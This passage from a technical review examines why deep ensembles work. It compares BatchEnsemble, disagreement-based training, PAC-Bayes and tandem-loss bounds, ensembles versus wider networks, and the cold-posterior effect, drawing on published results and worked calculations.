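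Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared BatchEnsemble with a single ResNet-18, a plain deep ensemble and MC dropout, which makes several predictions from one network while switching off random units. They trained each model on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The table's heavily corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with strong noise, blur or similar damage. Disagreement is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is zero when they all agree.

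| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | Disagreement | Log-loss, corrupted images | Disagreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | – | 2.545 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 2.357 | 0.008 |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| Plain deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 1.682 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble did about as well as the single network. On unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, its members' disagreement was only 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the plain ensemble, which was better at telling the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Across the three methods, more disagreement went with a lower log-loss. Three methods that differ in other respects are too few to establish a rule, but the Jensen gap would lead us to expect this order when the members are similarly good.

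To test whether BatchEnsemble's members were distinct, Zamyatin and colleagues trained four-member ensembles of a simple three-layer network on handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost always predicted the same label, even on corrupted or unfamiliar images, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. A plain ensemble's members differed clearly in both respects. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the sets of weights available to separate networks. The measured disagreement is more direct evidence than this proof, which concerns weights rather than predictions.

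BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale, because the original tests used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. They suspect that much of the original gain came from the larger networks rather than from ensembling, but they did not repeat the original settings, so their finding applies to smaller networks trained for less time.

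### Disagreement on other data

Training members to differ is difficult mostly on the training set. Networks that interpolate the training data already agree there, and forcing them to disagree worsens correct predictions. Several methods avoid both problems by training members to fit the labelled examples but disagree on other inputs, such as unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the model.

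Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every one of a camel shows sand. A network can then classify the training set perfectly using either the animal or the background. The two rules give different predictions on unlabelled photographs of cows on beaches, so a method that rewards disagreement on those photographs can produce one network that uses each rule. The reward doesn't fade when the training loss reaches zero, because it is computed on unlabelled photographs.

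Abe and colleagues surveyed earlier methods and found that significant gains in accuracy over plain ensembles came either from small networks or from additional data. D-BAT, which uses additional data, raised accuracy by about 1% on five of six data sets and by somewhat less than 10% on the sixth. DivDis improved accuracy on the group of examples the model handled worst, and ERD was better at detecting kinds of input missing from the training data.

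These results support a narrower claim than the bounds do. The bounds assume that training and test examples come from the same source, but the extra data often come from a different one. In the cow example, averaging the two networks may not help, since one of them is wrong on beaches. Someone has to find out which one, with a few labelled photographs or by other means, to get the full benefit of the diversity.

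### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Another way to account for diversity is to keep the members' training loss unchanged and choose the settings differently. People usually test a single network to decide when to stop training and how much regularisation to use to discourage overly complex solutions. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, argue that these settings need not be the best for an ensemble.

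Longer training can make a single network worse but improve the ensemble. A member's expected squared error is the sum of a part that all members share and a part that varies independently between them. Averaging five members divides only the second part by five. Suppose both parts are 0.5 when training stops early, and longer training changes them to 0.3 and 0.9. The single network's error rises from 1.0 to 1.2, but the ensemble's error falls from 0.60 to 0.48, so someone who tests only single networks would stop training too early in this case.

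Fredsgaard and Schmidt tuned the stopping time, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the temperature, which makes predicted probabilities more or less confident. On image, graph, tabular and text classification, they compared choosing these settings by the members' validation performance (individual tuning) with choosing them by the ensemble's (joint tuning). Joint tuning generally matched or improved on individual tuning, though the benefit varied widely between tasks. Jointly tuning the stopping time and the temperature gave the clearest gains, while jointly tuning weight decay mainly affected calibration.

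A drawback of joint tuning is that all members must set aside the same validation examples so that the ensemble's performance can be measured. Giving each member different validation examples makes the members more diverse and lets the ensemble as a whole learn from more of the data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which the members' validation sets partly overlap.

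## Are the bounds tight enough to explain anything?

Researchers use generalisation bounds in three ways, and looseness matters differently in each. A bound used as a certificate guarantees, for example, at most 8% errors on new data, so its value has to be low. A bound used as a training objective only needs its minimum in the right place, and adding 1,000 to it doesn't change which ensemble minimises it. A bound used to explain why one ensemble beats another has to differ between them in the same direction as their true errors, and here that difference has to come from the diversity term.

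### What the log-loss bound guarantees for a network

Masegosa's bound for ensembles uses a prior over all the parameter settings that a computer can store. A network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 3,200,000 such settings. With a uniform prior, −ln π(θ) is 3,200,000 × ln 2, or about 2.2 million nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Five distinct members reduce the KL divergence by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

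With 50,000 training examples and c = 1, the KL penalty is 44 per example. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a log-loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. So even if the ensemble fits every training example perfectly, the bound can't guarantee that it does better than uniform guessing.

The penalty alone falls below 2.3, the loss from guessing, only for networks with fewer than about 5,200 parameters, and ResNet20 has about 270,000. A prior that gave more weight to the kind of settings that training reaches would reduce the penalty. For the network with 100,000 parameters, the prior would have to reduce it from 32 bits per parameter to about 1.7 just to match guessing.

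Raising c shrinks the KL penalty but increases the contribution of the remainder ψ′, which depends on the unknown data source. Suppose the loss inside the bound fluctuates across examples no more than a normal variable with standard deviation 1. The remainder then adds at most c, so the two terms total at most 44/c + c. This sum is smallest at c = 6.7, where it is still 13.3. The assumption is also optimistic under a uniform prior, because many 32-bit settings contain extremely large weights, and such networks can be wrong with near-total confidence.

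Hauptvogel and Igel argue that bounds of this kind stop being valid once the networks have trained on the same data. That is true if the prior covers only the trained networks, since a prior must not depend on the training data. Masegosa's theorem still holds after training because its prior covers every storable network in advance. The 2.2 million nats come from covering so many networks.

### Can a loose bound still rank ensembles?

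The bound is also of little use for ranking ensembles of interpolating networks, even if the constant error of 44 is ignored. Under the uniform prior, the penalty is the same for every ensemble of five distinct members, so the ranking depends only on the members' average training loss minus the diversity term. Both are close to zero for interpolating networks. If the members' average training loss is below 0.004 in every candidate ensemble, no two bounds can differ by more than 0.004, however much the ensembles' test losses differ.

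With a normal prior centred on zero, the penalty varies with the size of the weights. If the prior has unit variance, adding 1,000 to a network's sum of squared weights adds 0.01 per example to the penalty, which is more than the training terms can contribute. The bound therefore ranks interpolating ensembles mostly by weight size.

The inequality underneath the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the bound itself. When Ortega and colleagues measured its terms on test data, the log-loss version with the tighter diversity term came fairly close to the true ensemble loss. The case for diversity therefore rests on that inequality, which anyone can check with test data, and the PAC-Bayes step adds no numerical support for large networks. Masegosa calls the bound a clear explanation of why ensembles need diversity, but says exploring that claim is outside the paper's scope.

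### Weighting trained networks on held-out data

Hauptvogel and Igel made the penalty small by using a PAC-Bayes bound only to choose the voting weights. They trained the networks in the ordinary way, froze them, and then chose the weights with labelled examples that weren't used to train any of the networks. The prior therefore covers the trained networks instead of all storable networks. With a uniform prior over 120 networks, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 120, about 4.8.

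Their bound is the tandem-loss bound of Masegosa and colleagues. Let t̂ be the share of held-out examples on which two members drawn by their voting weights are both wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every weighting ρ and every λ between 0 and 2 at once,

error of the vote ≤ 4 × [ t̂/(1 − λ/2) + (2 KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n) ].

The parameter λ plays the same role as c. Because the bound holds for every λ, a user can choose the best λ after seeing the data. Unlike the log-loss bound, this bound has no unknown remainder.

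With a tandem loss of 0.05 on 5,000 held-out examples, equal weights and δ = 0.05, the best λ is 0.22, and the bound limits the vote's error to 25.7%. Four times the tandem loss accounts for 20 percentage points of that, and the uncertainty from having only 5,000 examples accounts for the other 5.7. More held-out data would tighten the bound only by reducing the 5.7 points.

Hauptvogel and Igel tested ensembles on IMDB film reviews, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and EyePACS, a set of retina photographs that doctors graded for diabetic eye disease. They trained 50 networks for IMDB, 10 for EyePACS and 30 for each CIFAR setting, and drew ensembles from these pools five times. To avoid shrinking the training set, they chose the ensemble weights on half of the test set, measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

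They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison, because a method that needs no held-out data could have trained on those examples. The comparison does fit cases where new labelled data arrive only after training, such as when a hospital adapts a model that someone else built.

The table gives their results for ordinary training. The guarantees are for majority votes and the accuracies are for averaged probabilities, but the two rules' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points here. WRN28-10 is a residual network about ten times as wide as a standard one.

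| Network and data | Best single network | Equal weights | Optimised weights | Guarantee, equal weights | Guarantee, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, IMDB | 85.3% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 42.5% | 74.3% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 55.9% | 79.2% |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 79.4% | 83.3% |
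| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 17.2% | 27.7% |
| ResNet50, EyePACS | 89.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 68.6% | 69.5% |

These guarantees are no longer vacuous, but they are weak. For ResNet20, the optimised vote is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be right on at least 74.3% of new photographs, and its measured accuracy was 93.8%. The EyePACS guarantee of 69.5% is lower than the 80.8% a program would score by always answering "no", since only 19.2% of the test images show disease serious enough to threaten sight.

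A plain test set gives a much stronger guarantee. If a user fixes equal weights in advance and the vote gets 93.8% of 5,000 held-out examples right, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, guarantees at least 92.1% accuracy with the same confidence. A user who wants to tune the weights can choose them on 2,500 examples and test the vote on the other 2,500, which puts the guarantee about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy. The tandem-loss bound allows both steps on the same examples, but its factor of four weakens the guarantee far more than splitting the data does.

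### What the optimised weights changed

Hauptvogel and Igel found that optimising the ensemble weights of finished networks hardly affected accuracy. The optimised and equal-weight ensembles matched to within 0.1 percentage points, with a slight gain on IMDB.

Optimising the weights raises the ResNet20 guarantee much more, from 42.5% to 74.3%, but most of that improvement seems to come from removing poor checkpoints. In each CIFAR run, Hauptvogel and Igel saved five versions of the network, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and the equal-weight vote counts the early ones as much as the finished ones. In a separate ResNet20 experiment without checkpoints, the guarantee was 71.8% with both equal and optimised weights. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it rose only from 79.9% to 80.0%.

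Optimising the weights is still useful when an ensemble includes every checkpoint from a training run. Adding all the checkpoints at equal weight lowered the ResNet110 ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.4% to 78.0%, and optimised weights brought it back to 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, they restored the WRN28-10 ensemble from 96.0% to 96.7%. In both cases, the weighted ensemble at best matched one without the checkpoints. EyePACS was a small exception, where checkpoints raised accuracy from 91.0% to 91.3%.

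The clearest gain came from snapshot ensembles, which raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save a network at the end of each cycle. On IMDB, combining the last network from each of eight runs gave only 74.1% accuracy. Using all 80 snapshots with optimised weights raised this to 87.4%, the best result on that data set, with 400 epochs of training in total. Hauptvogel and Igel conclude that the weighting can replace early stopping, since users no longer have to guess when each network was at its best. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised the accuracy of ResNet20 snapshots from 89.4% to 90.8%, three points below the plain ensemble.

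### Why a first-order bound picks one network

Hauptvogel and Igel also tried choosing the weights with a first-order bound, and it put practically all the weight on a single network.

The cause is the same one that makes the Bayesian posterior settle on a single model. With a uniform prior, each network's weight is proportional to e^(−λ × number of held-out errors). With 5,000 held-out examples and networks that err on about 8% of them, the best λ is about 0.2. Two networks with error rates of 8.0% and 8.4% differ by 20 errors, so the better one gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the other. With 50,000 held-out examples, the same gap is 200 errors and the best λ is about 0.07, so the ratio grows to about a million. The weights depend only on how many errors each network makes, not on whether the networks fail on different photographs.

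The tandem loss does use it. Let w be the weight on the better network, and suppose both networks are wrong together on 5% of the examples. Leaving out the small penalty, the objective is

0.080w² + 2 × 0.050w(1 − w) + 0.084(1 − w)².

The expected tandem loss is the probability that two networks, drawn independently according to the ensemble weights, both misclassify an example. It is lowest when the better network has weight w = 0.53, where it equals 0.066, compared with 0.080 for the better network alone. If the weaker network instead failed on every example that the better one gets wrong, the rate at which both err would rise from 0.050 to 0.080 and the minimum would move to w = 1, leaving the weaker network with no weight. Minimizing this loss also removes a poor checkpoint that repeats all the errors of a finished network, but keeps one that gets some of those examples right.

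In the experiments, the second-order weights were spread over many training runs. They tended to fall on the last checkpoints of each run under ordinary training, but also on intermediate checkpoints under the cyclic schedule.

### Plain ensembles against Bayesian ones

The same study compared plain ensembles with published results for ensembles sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The samplers included versions of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that it samples many probable parameter settings instead of stopping at one.

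| Network and data | Plain ensemble | Members | Bayesian ensemble | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, IMDB | 87.1% | 40 | 87.0% | 7 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 24 | 93.6% | 27 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 20 | 95.5% | 10 |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 24 | 96.7% | 10 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 79.4% | 24 | 78.1% | 10 |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 24 | 82.8% | 10 |
| ResNet50, EyePACS | 91.0% | 8 | 90.9% | 5 |

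Six of the seven comparisons are practically ties. The exception is ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, where the plain ensemble led by 1.3 points.

The plain ensembles had more members in six cases, which favours them. But the Bayesian figures for ResNet110 and WRN28-10 came from a group whose single networks were notably better than those of Hauptvogel and Igel, and the Bayesian methods started from those better networks. Either method could therefore do better in a matched test.

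Hauptvogel and Igel dealt with the difference in computation by fixing the total number of training epochs and varying how many networks shared them. They did not count the time that Bayesian methods spend sampling. With 1,500 epochs on CIFAR-10, ensembles of ResNet20 networks reached 93.7% accuracy with optimised weights, against 93.6% for the Bayesian reference. With 500 epochs on IMDB, the figures were 87.3% and 87.0%. Some ways of dividing the epochs among networks did worse, so a user would have to find a good division.

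These comparisons all concern accuracy. Bayesian ensembles could still give better probabilities, and Hauptvogel and Igel accept that such ensembles are better calibrated than a single network. The results count against the claim that sampling from the posterior is an especially good way to choose members for an accurate ensemble. They don't show why the ensembles are accurate, because a good approximation to the Bayesian average could reach the same accuracy as an ensemble that only cancels errors.

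### How well the tandem-loss bound ranks ensembles

For each network and data set, the appendix to the same study lists the guarantee and the measured accuracy of several variants, including plain ensembles, bagged ones, snapshots and ensembles with a limited training budget. To check whether the guarantees rank the variants correctly, we can compare them in pairs within each network and data set. This gives 57 pairs, 53 of which have no tie in either number. In 44 of those 53, the variant with the higher guarantee also had the more accurate vote.

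In the other nine pairs, the accuracies differed by half a percentage point or less. The bound ranked the three best WRN28-10 variants on CIFAR-10 in reverse order of accuracy. It guaranteed 84.8%, 83.4% and 83.3% for ensembles whose votes were right on 96.4%, 96.5% and 96.6% of the images. So the bound reliably separates good ensembles from clearly worse ones, but not ensembles with similar accuracy, and most attempts to improve on the plain ensemble change its accuracy only slightly.

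This supports the tandem loss as a description of what makes a vote accurate. It is weaker evidence for diversity, because the tandem loss also falls when members make fewer errors. Bagging, for example, should make the members more varied, although Hauptvogel and Igel did not measure by how much. It weakened the guarantee and lowered the accuracy in every setting, from 79.3% to 77.1% for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 (with optimised weights). The bound ranked these ensembles correctly because the members' loss in quality outweighed any variety they gained.

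### A tighter bound for a worse vote

Two recent papers give tighter guarantees for majority votes. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an exact relation between the vote's error R and the members' average error e. Let a be the average share of the voting weight on wrong members when the vote is right, and b the same share when the vote is wrong. Then e = bR + a(1 − R), and so

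R = (e − a)/(b − a).

In the worst case, a is 0 and b is ½, which gives the factor-two bound. However, the voting weights often make a share of exactly one half impossible. With three equally weighted members, the vote is wrong only when at least two members are wrong, so b is at least 2/3 and R is at most 1.5e. If each member errs 30% of the time, the bound on R falls from 60% to 45%.

Finding the smallest possible losing share in general requires dividing the weights into two groups as evenly as possible. Computer scientists call this the partition problem, and Leblanc and Germain name their bound after it.

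The improvement depends on the weights being hard to split evenly. With 101 equally weighted members, b can be as low as 0.505, and the bound is almost the factor-two bound. If one member has 90% of the weight and ten others have 1% each, every wrong vote must include the dominant member, so the factor is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Tightening the guarantee therefore favours a vote that one member controls. Leblanc and Germain's procedure pushes the weights in that direction after training, by setting the smallest to zero and moving weight from small ones to large ones for as long as the bound keeps falling.

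The bound was tested on 12 data sets, seven with decision stumps (rules that test a single feature) and five with forests of 200 trees. The partition bound was always at least as tight as the alternatives. For the five forest data sets, the table shows the guaranteed maximum error, then the measured test error.

| Data set | First-order bound | Second-order bound | Partition bound |
|---|---|---|---|
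| MNIST | 26.9% / 8.0% | 44.7% / 4.4% | 23.6% / 22.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7% / 17.1% | 58.6% / 13.0% | 26.6% / 25.4% |
| PEND | 12.0% / 2.5% | 17.1% / 1.5% | 8.9% / 1.4% |
| SENSOR | 16.8% / 4.1% | 21.2% / 3.9% | 1.4% / 0.4% |
| PROTEIN | 84.9% / 34.9% | 138.3% / 36.6% | 55.8% / 53.8% |

On MNIST, the vote with the tightest guarantee has five times the test error of the vote with the loosest guarantee, probably because a few trees dominate it. A second version of Leblanc and Germain's bound, which treats the whole set of weights as random, gave a vote with a test error of 4.3% and a guarantee of 31.3%. They report the version with the lowest bound for each data set, so on MNIST they chose the less accurate vote. On PEND and SENSOR, however, the vote with the tightest bound also had the lowest error.

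The second-order bound was looser than the first-order bound on all 12 data sets, yet minimizing it produced weighted votes with a lower average test error on ten, the same on one and a higher one on PROTEIN. Several of the ten improvements are within the noise, but those on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ADULT (15.8% against 22.2%) are large. A bound that credits members for failing on different examples can therefore give a looser guarantee and still be the better objective for choosing weights.

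### A guarantee for one fixed vote

The September 2026 bound of Bastian and colleagues covers a vote whose weights come from a single random draw. Let P be the prior over sets of weights, Q the distribution learned from the data and ρ the set drawn from Q. Write kl(p‖q) for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error of the vote ‖ true error of the vote) ≤ (1/n) [ ln(Q(ρ)/P(ρ)) + ln(2√n/δ) ].

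The penalty, ln(Q(ρ)/P(ρ)), compares how likely the drawn weights ρ are under Q and under P. If the penalty is 100 and the vote errs on 6% of 50,000 examples, its true error is at most 7.7% with 95% confidence. That confidence level accounts for randomness in both the data and the draw of the weights, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone redraws the weights until they get a good vote.

All the methods that Bastian and colleagues compared had similar test errors on binary and multiclass data sets, with both stumps and trees. On PROTEIN, the first-order and second-order bounds were too loose to guarantee anything. The bound for one fixed vote was usually looser than the bounds for a vote that redraws its weights for every prediction, but only slightly.

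In the multiclass case, the members are trees that learn from data, so Bastian and colleagues split the training set, grew a forest on each half and evaluated it on the other. The resulting guarantee limits the average error of the two forests' votes. If the two votes are weighted equally, either one alone could err up to twice as often as the guaranteed figure.

Neither paper tested neural networks. To use these bounds on a deep ensemble, someone would have to hold out data or train each network on only part of it. The drop that Hauptvogel and Igel saw with bagging suggests that training on only part of the data would reduce accuracy on data sets as small as CIFAR.

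## Does the gain come from a wrong model, too little data or too small a network?

A guarantee on held-out data can show that an ensemble works without showing why. Measuring how the ensemble's advantage over a single network changes as the training set and the network grow should help identify the reason.

The debate over the Bayesian account led to two predictions. As data grow, an ensemble's gain from mixing wrong models should level off above zero, while a gain that comes from having too little data should fade. The gain could also come from using small networks. Their average can represent a function that no single one of them can, but one larger network could represent it too.

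| Source of the advantage | More data, same network size | Same data, one larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Levels off above zero | Falls short of the ensemble |
| Too little data | Fades towards zero | Still benefits from averaging |
| Too small a network | Remains while the network is too small | Matches the ensemble |

The first and last rows overlap, since a network too small to express the true probabilities is itself a wrong model. They differ only when a larger network wouldn't fix the model. In the two-curve regression task of Morningstar and colleagues, for example, every network predicts a single peak, however wide it is. A large enough classifier can output almost any probabilities for each image, so a wrong model in classification usually means a network that is too small.

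### A model in which averaging equals widening

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) studies the effect of size in a model simple enough to solve, the random feature regressor. This model has one hidden layer and, as in the random feature classifier described earlier, only its output weights are trained. Each of its D hidden units, or features, computes a fixed random function of the input, such as max(0, ω·x) for a random vector ω. With more features than training examples (D > n), many choices of output weights fit the training labels exactly, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares. The ensemble members share one training set and differ only in their random features, much as the members of a plain deep ensemble differ in their random starts.

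To compare an ensemble with a wider model, split each feature's value at a new input into two parts. One part follows linearly from the feature's values at the training inputs, and the other is an uncorrelated leftover. Each member's prediction then splits in the same way:

member's prediction = prediction of an infinitely wide model + error from the leftovers.

The first term is the same for every member. If the errors average to zero, an infinite ensemble makes the same prediction at every input as a single infinitely wide model, so averaging the members has no advantage over widening one of them.

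The errors average to zero when the features behave like draws from a normal distribution, as earlier work assumed. Dern and colleagues state the result under much weaker conditions, chiefly that the features have no heavy tails and that every member can fit any training labels. These conditions don't quite guarantee that the members' average prediction equals the infinitely wide model's. A counterexample has one training input with label 1 and members with two features each, where each feature is equally likely to be kind A or kind B. Kind A has the value 1 at both the training input and the new input, and kind B has the value 2 at the training input and 0 at the new one. Members with two A features predict 1 at the new input, mixed members predict 0.2, and members with two B features predict 0. Their average is 0.35, but the infinitely wide model predicts 0.2. The proof fails at the step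 that bounds an average of fractions by the average of their numerators.

The mismatch shrinks as members get wider. With 200 features per member, the average in this example is about 0.201. In simulations with six training points and 200 features, Dern and colleagues could see no difference between 10,000 averaged members and the infinitely wide model. The result is therefore a close approximation for wide members.

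A fairer comparison gives the ensemble and the single model the same total number of features. For normally distributed features, the variance of a model's prediction is proportional to 1/(D − n − 1), where D is its number of features and n is the number of training examples. With 12 examples, averaging four members with 200 features each gives a variance proportional to 1/748, against 1/787 for one model with 800 features. With 100 examples, four members with 120 features each give 1/76, against 1/379 for one model with 480. The single model is far better in the second case because each member has barely enough features to fit the data. Dern and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference at equal budgets for more general features, but it contains a term that doesn't shrink as the models widen, so the calculation above is more informative.

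With a ridge penalty, which discourages large output weights, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model are no longer exactly equal, even for normally distributed features. Dern and colleagues prove that the difference between them changes at most in proportion to the strength of the penalty, so a small penalty makes little difference. Earlier work by Jacot and colleagues found that, for normally distributed features, the ensemble acts like an infinitely wide model with a slightly stronger penalty. By their formula, the penalty is at most about 6% stronger with 12 examples and 200 features. When members have fewer features than examples, averaging them has an effect like that of a ridge penalty whose strength depends on their width, which widening alone does not have.

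Dern and colleagues also tested fully trained networks, using 12,000 examples of California house prices. Large ensembles of narrow networks made quite different predictions from one large network, but the difference shrank once the members were big enough to fit the training data. Ensembles of networks 256 units wide had about the same error as single networks with equally many parameters. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles trained from different starting weights agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with a single large network. Dern and colleagues suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate this. The test covers one regression task, and the theory leaves out feature learning, which is much of what a deep network does.

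In this model, disagreement between members measures how far each one is from its infinitely wide version, which needn't reflect a shortage of data. For normally distributed features, the disagreement is also proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, so the Bayesian interpretation holds in that case. In simulations with ordinary ReLU features, disagreement and Gaussian process uncertainty differed substantially.

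### One larger network against four smaller ones

Image classifiers are a more realistic test. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, which is four times as wide as a ResNet-18. The ensemble and the wide network both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newer photographs of CIFAR10.1.

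The single wide network that matched the ensemble had roughly four times as many weights as the whole ensemble, because making a network four times as wide multiplies its weights by about 16. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and that the choice between them may depend on how much computing power is available.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles perform better than single networks on data that differ from the training set. A single network's accuracy on shifted photographs is largely predictable from its accuracy on ordinary ones. They fitted lines to this relation separately for single networks and for ensembles, using 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. The correlations all exceeded 0.84, and the coefficients of the two sets of lines differed by at most 1%. An ensemble was therefore about as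 accurate on shifted photographs as a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The results were similar for log-loss and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures.

The same paper gives some evidence against the idea that members disagree mainly because there is too little data. When the members of a deep ensemble were equally unsure on average, they disagreed by nearly the same amount whether the images were ordinary or shifted. If too little data were the main cause, they should have disagreed more on the shifted images, as happened with exact Bayesian inference on a small problem.

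Larger networks still benefit from ensembling, even though a single larger network can match an ensemble of smaller ones. In Hauptvogel and Igel's CIFAR-10 results, averaging removed 24% of the best single network's errors for ResNet20, 23% for ResNet110 and 15% for the much wider WRN28-10. These networks also differ in design, so size may not be the only reason the benefit shrinks.

### A hundred members per ensemble

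Most of these experiments used ensembles of four or five members. In *Agree to Disagree*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained 100 copies of a network for each combination of two architectures, five widths and three image data sets, 3,000 networks in all. Copies of the same network gave the true label different probabilities on individual images, but the distribution of those probabilities over the whole test set was almost the same for each copy.

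Large classifiers usually give the true label a probability close to 0 or 1. For an idealised network that always gives exactly 0 or 1, Wang and Wang derived how the ensemble's score changes with the number of members M. The score here is the squared shortfall of the true label's probability from 1. In terms of the members' error rate e and their tandem loss t, its expected value is

t + (e − t)/M.

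Suppose each network errs on e = 10% of images and two networks err together on t = 6%. One network scores 0.100, an ensemble of five scores 0.068 and an ensemble of a hundred scores 0.0604. We can estimate e and t from two trained networks, and so predict how much a large ensemble would gain before training it. In Wang and Wang's experiments, the predicted curves nearly matched the measured ones.

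Wang and Wang conclude that ensembling and widening work in different ways. Adding members removes only the error that the members don't share, while widening improves each member. They found that the two methods brought similar improvements, so we can't infer from similar scores alone that the gains have the same cause.

Abe and colleagues also compared, for each image, how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18, the reference network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, which Abe and colleagues took as evidence that diversity measures what extra capacity would bring. Wang and Wang replaced the wide network with a second small one and saw the same trend. Any other network will probably do better on an image that the reference network gets badly wrong. Abe and colleagues had found correlations about as high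 between two matched ensembles and between two single models, but a shared reference network would raise those correlations too.

Wang and Wang also claim that Jensen's inequality does not explain why ensembles work, because it compares an ensemble only with its average member. They prove that an ensemble of idealised networks beats its best member. But their proof assumes that all members have the same distribution of predictions, which gives every member the same loss. The best member is then no better than the average one, so Jensen's inequality is enough to prove the result. They do add evidence that copies of one network are about equally good. They trained without data augmentation or momentum, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to better-trained networks.

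### Why sharpened posteriors predict better

Bayesian neural networks offer a different test of whether classifiers are misspecified. The constant c in the PAC-Bayes bound controls how heavily the best weighting counts the data, and c = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. Setting c above 1 gives a cold posterior, with temperature T = 1/c, which puts more weight on networks that fit the data well. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) named the cold-posterior effect, in which cold posteriors predict better than the Bayesian posterior. If the prior and the model were right and the computation exact, raising c above 1 shouldn't improve predictions.

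One explanation is that the model or prior is wrong. Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 are carefully curated and that the usual likelihood ignores this. If three people label each image independently and the curators keep only images on which all three agree, each label carries the weight of three observations, so counting it more than once is reasonable. Others point to the normal priors on weights, which researchers choose mostly for convenience. Priors with heavier tails reduced the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks but not in convolutional ones. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested three such explanations and still described the effect as poorly understood.

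Masegosa's theory of wrong models does not predict the cold posterior effect. When a mixture of wrong models is best, the posterior should be more spread out, whereas a cold posterior is sharper. In the coin example after ten flips, doubling the weight of the data raises the Bayesian average's log-loss from 0.740 to 0.775, while halving it lowers the loss to 0.687. Wenzel and colleagues called Masegosa's analysis compelling and thought its alternative posteriors might be better targets, but said the analysis doesn't fully explain cold posteriors.

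Masegosa later helped to develop another explanation, with Zhang, Wu and Ortega, in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (2024). Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, sets it out at length. Let S(θ) = n L̂(θ, D) be a network's total training loss. As c rises, the posterior's average training loss changes at the rate

d E[S]/dc = −Var(S),

where the average and the variance are over the posterior. A variance is never negative, so sharpening always improves the fit to the training data. If sharpening also improves predictions on new data, some other weighting does better on both, and Zhang defines this as underfitting. Without underfitting there can be no cold-posterior effect.

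The argument rules out overfitting as the cause but does little to explain the underfitting. Sharpening always lowers the training loss, so if it also improves predictions on new data, that counts as underfitting by definition.

In Zhang's experiments, the effect appeared in linear regression, where the posterior can be computed exactly, so poor approximation can't be the only cause. Sharpening the posterior helped when the model assumed more noise than the data contained, and softening it helped when the model assumed too little, so a wrong model can make either one useful. In the same regression task, the effect was much weaker with 50 data points than with five. In tests on handwritten digits, a very narrow prior kept a small convolutional network from fitting the training set and produced a strong effect. A wider prior or a larger network reduced it.

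Wenzel and colleagues, by contrast, had found a stronger effect in larger networks. Zhang attributes the disagreement to their having sharpened the prior along with the likelihood. Sharpening both doesn't necessarily improve the fit to the training data, so the underfitting argument doesn't apply to their results.

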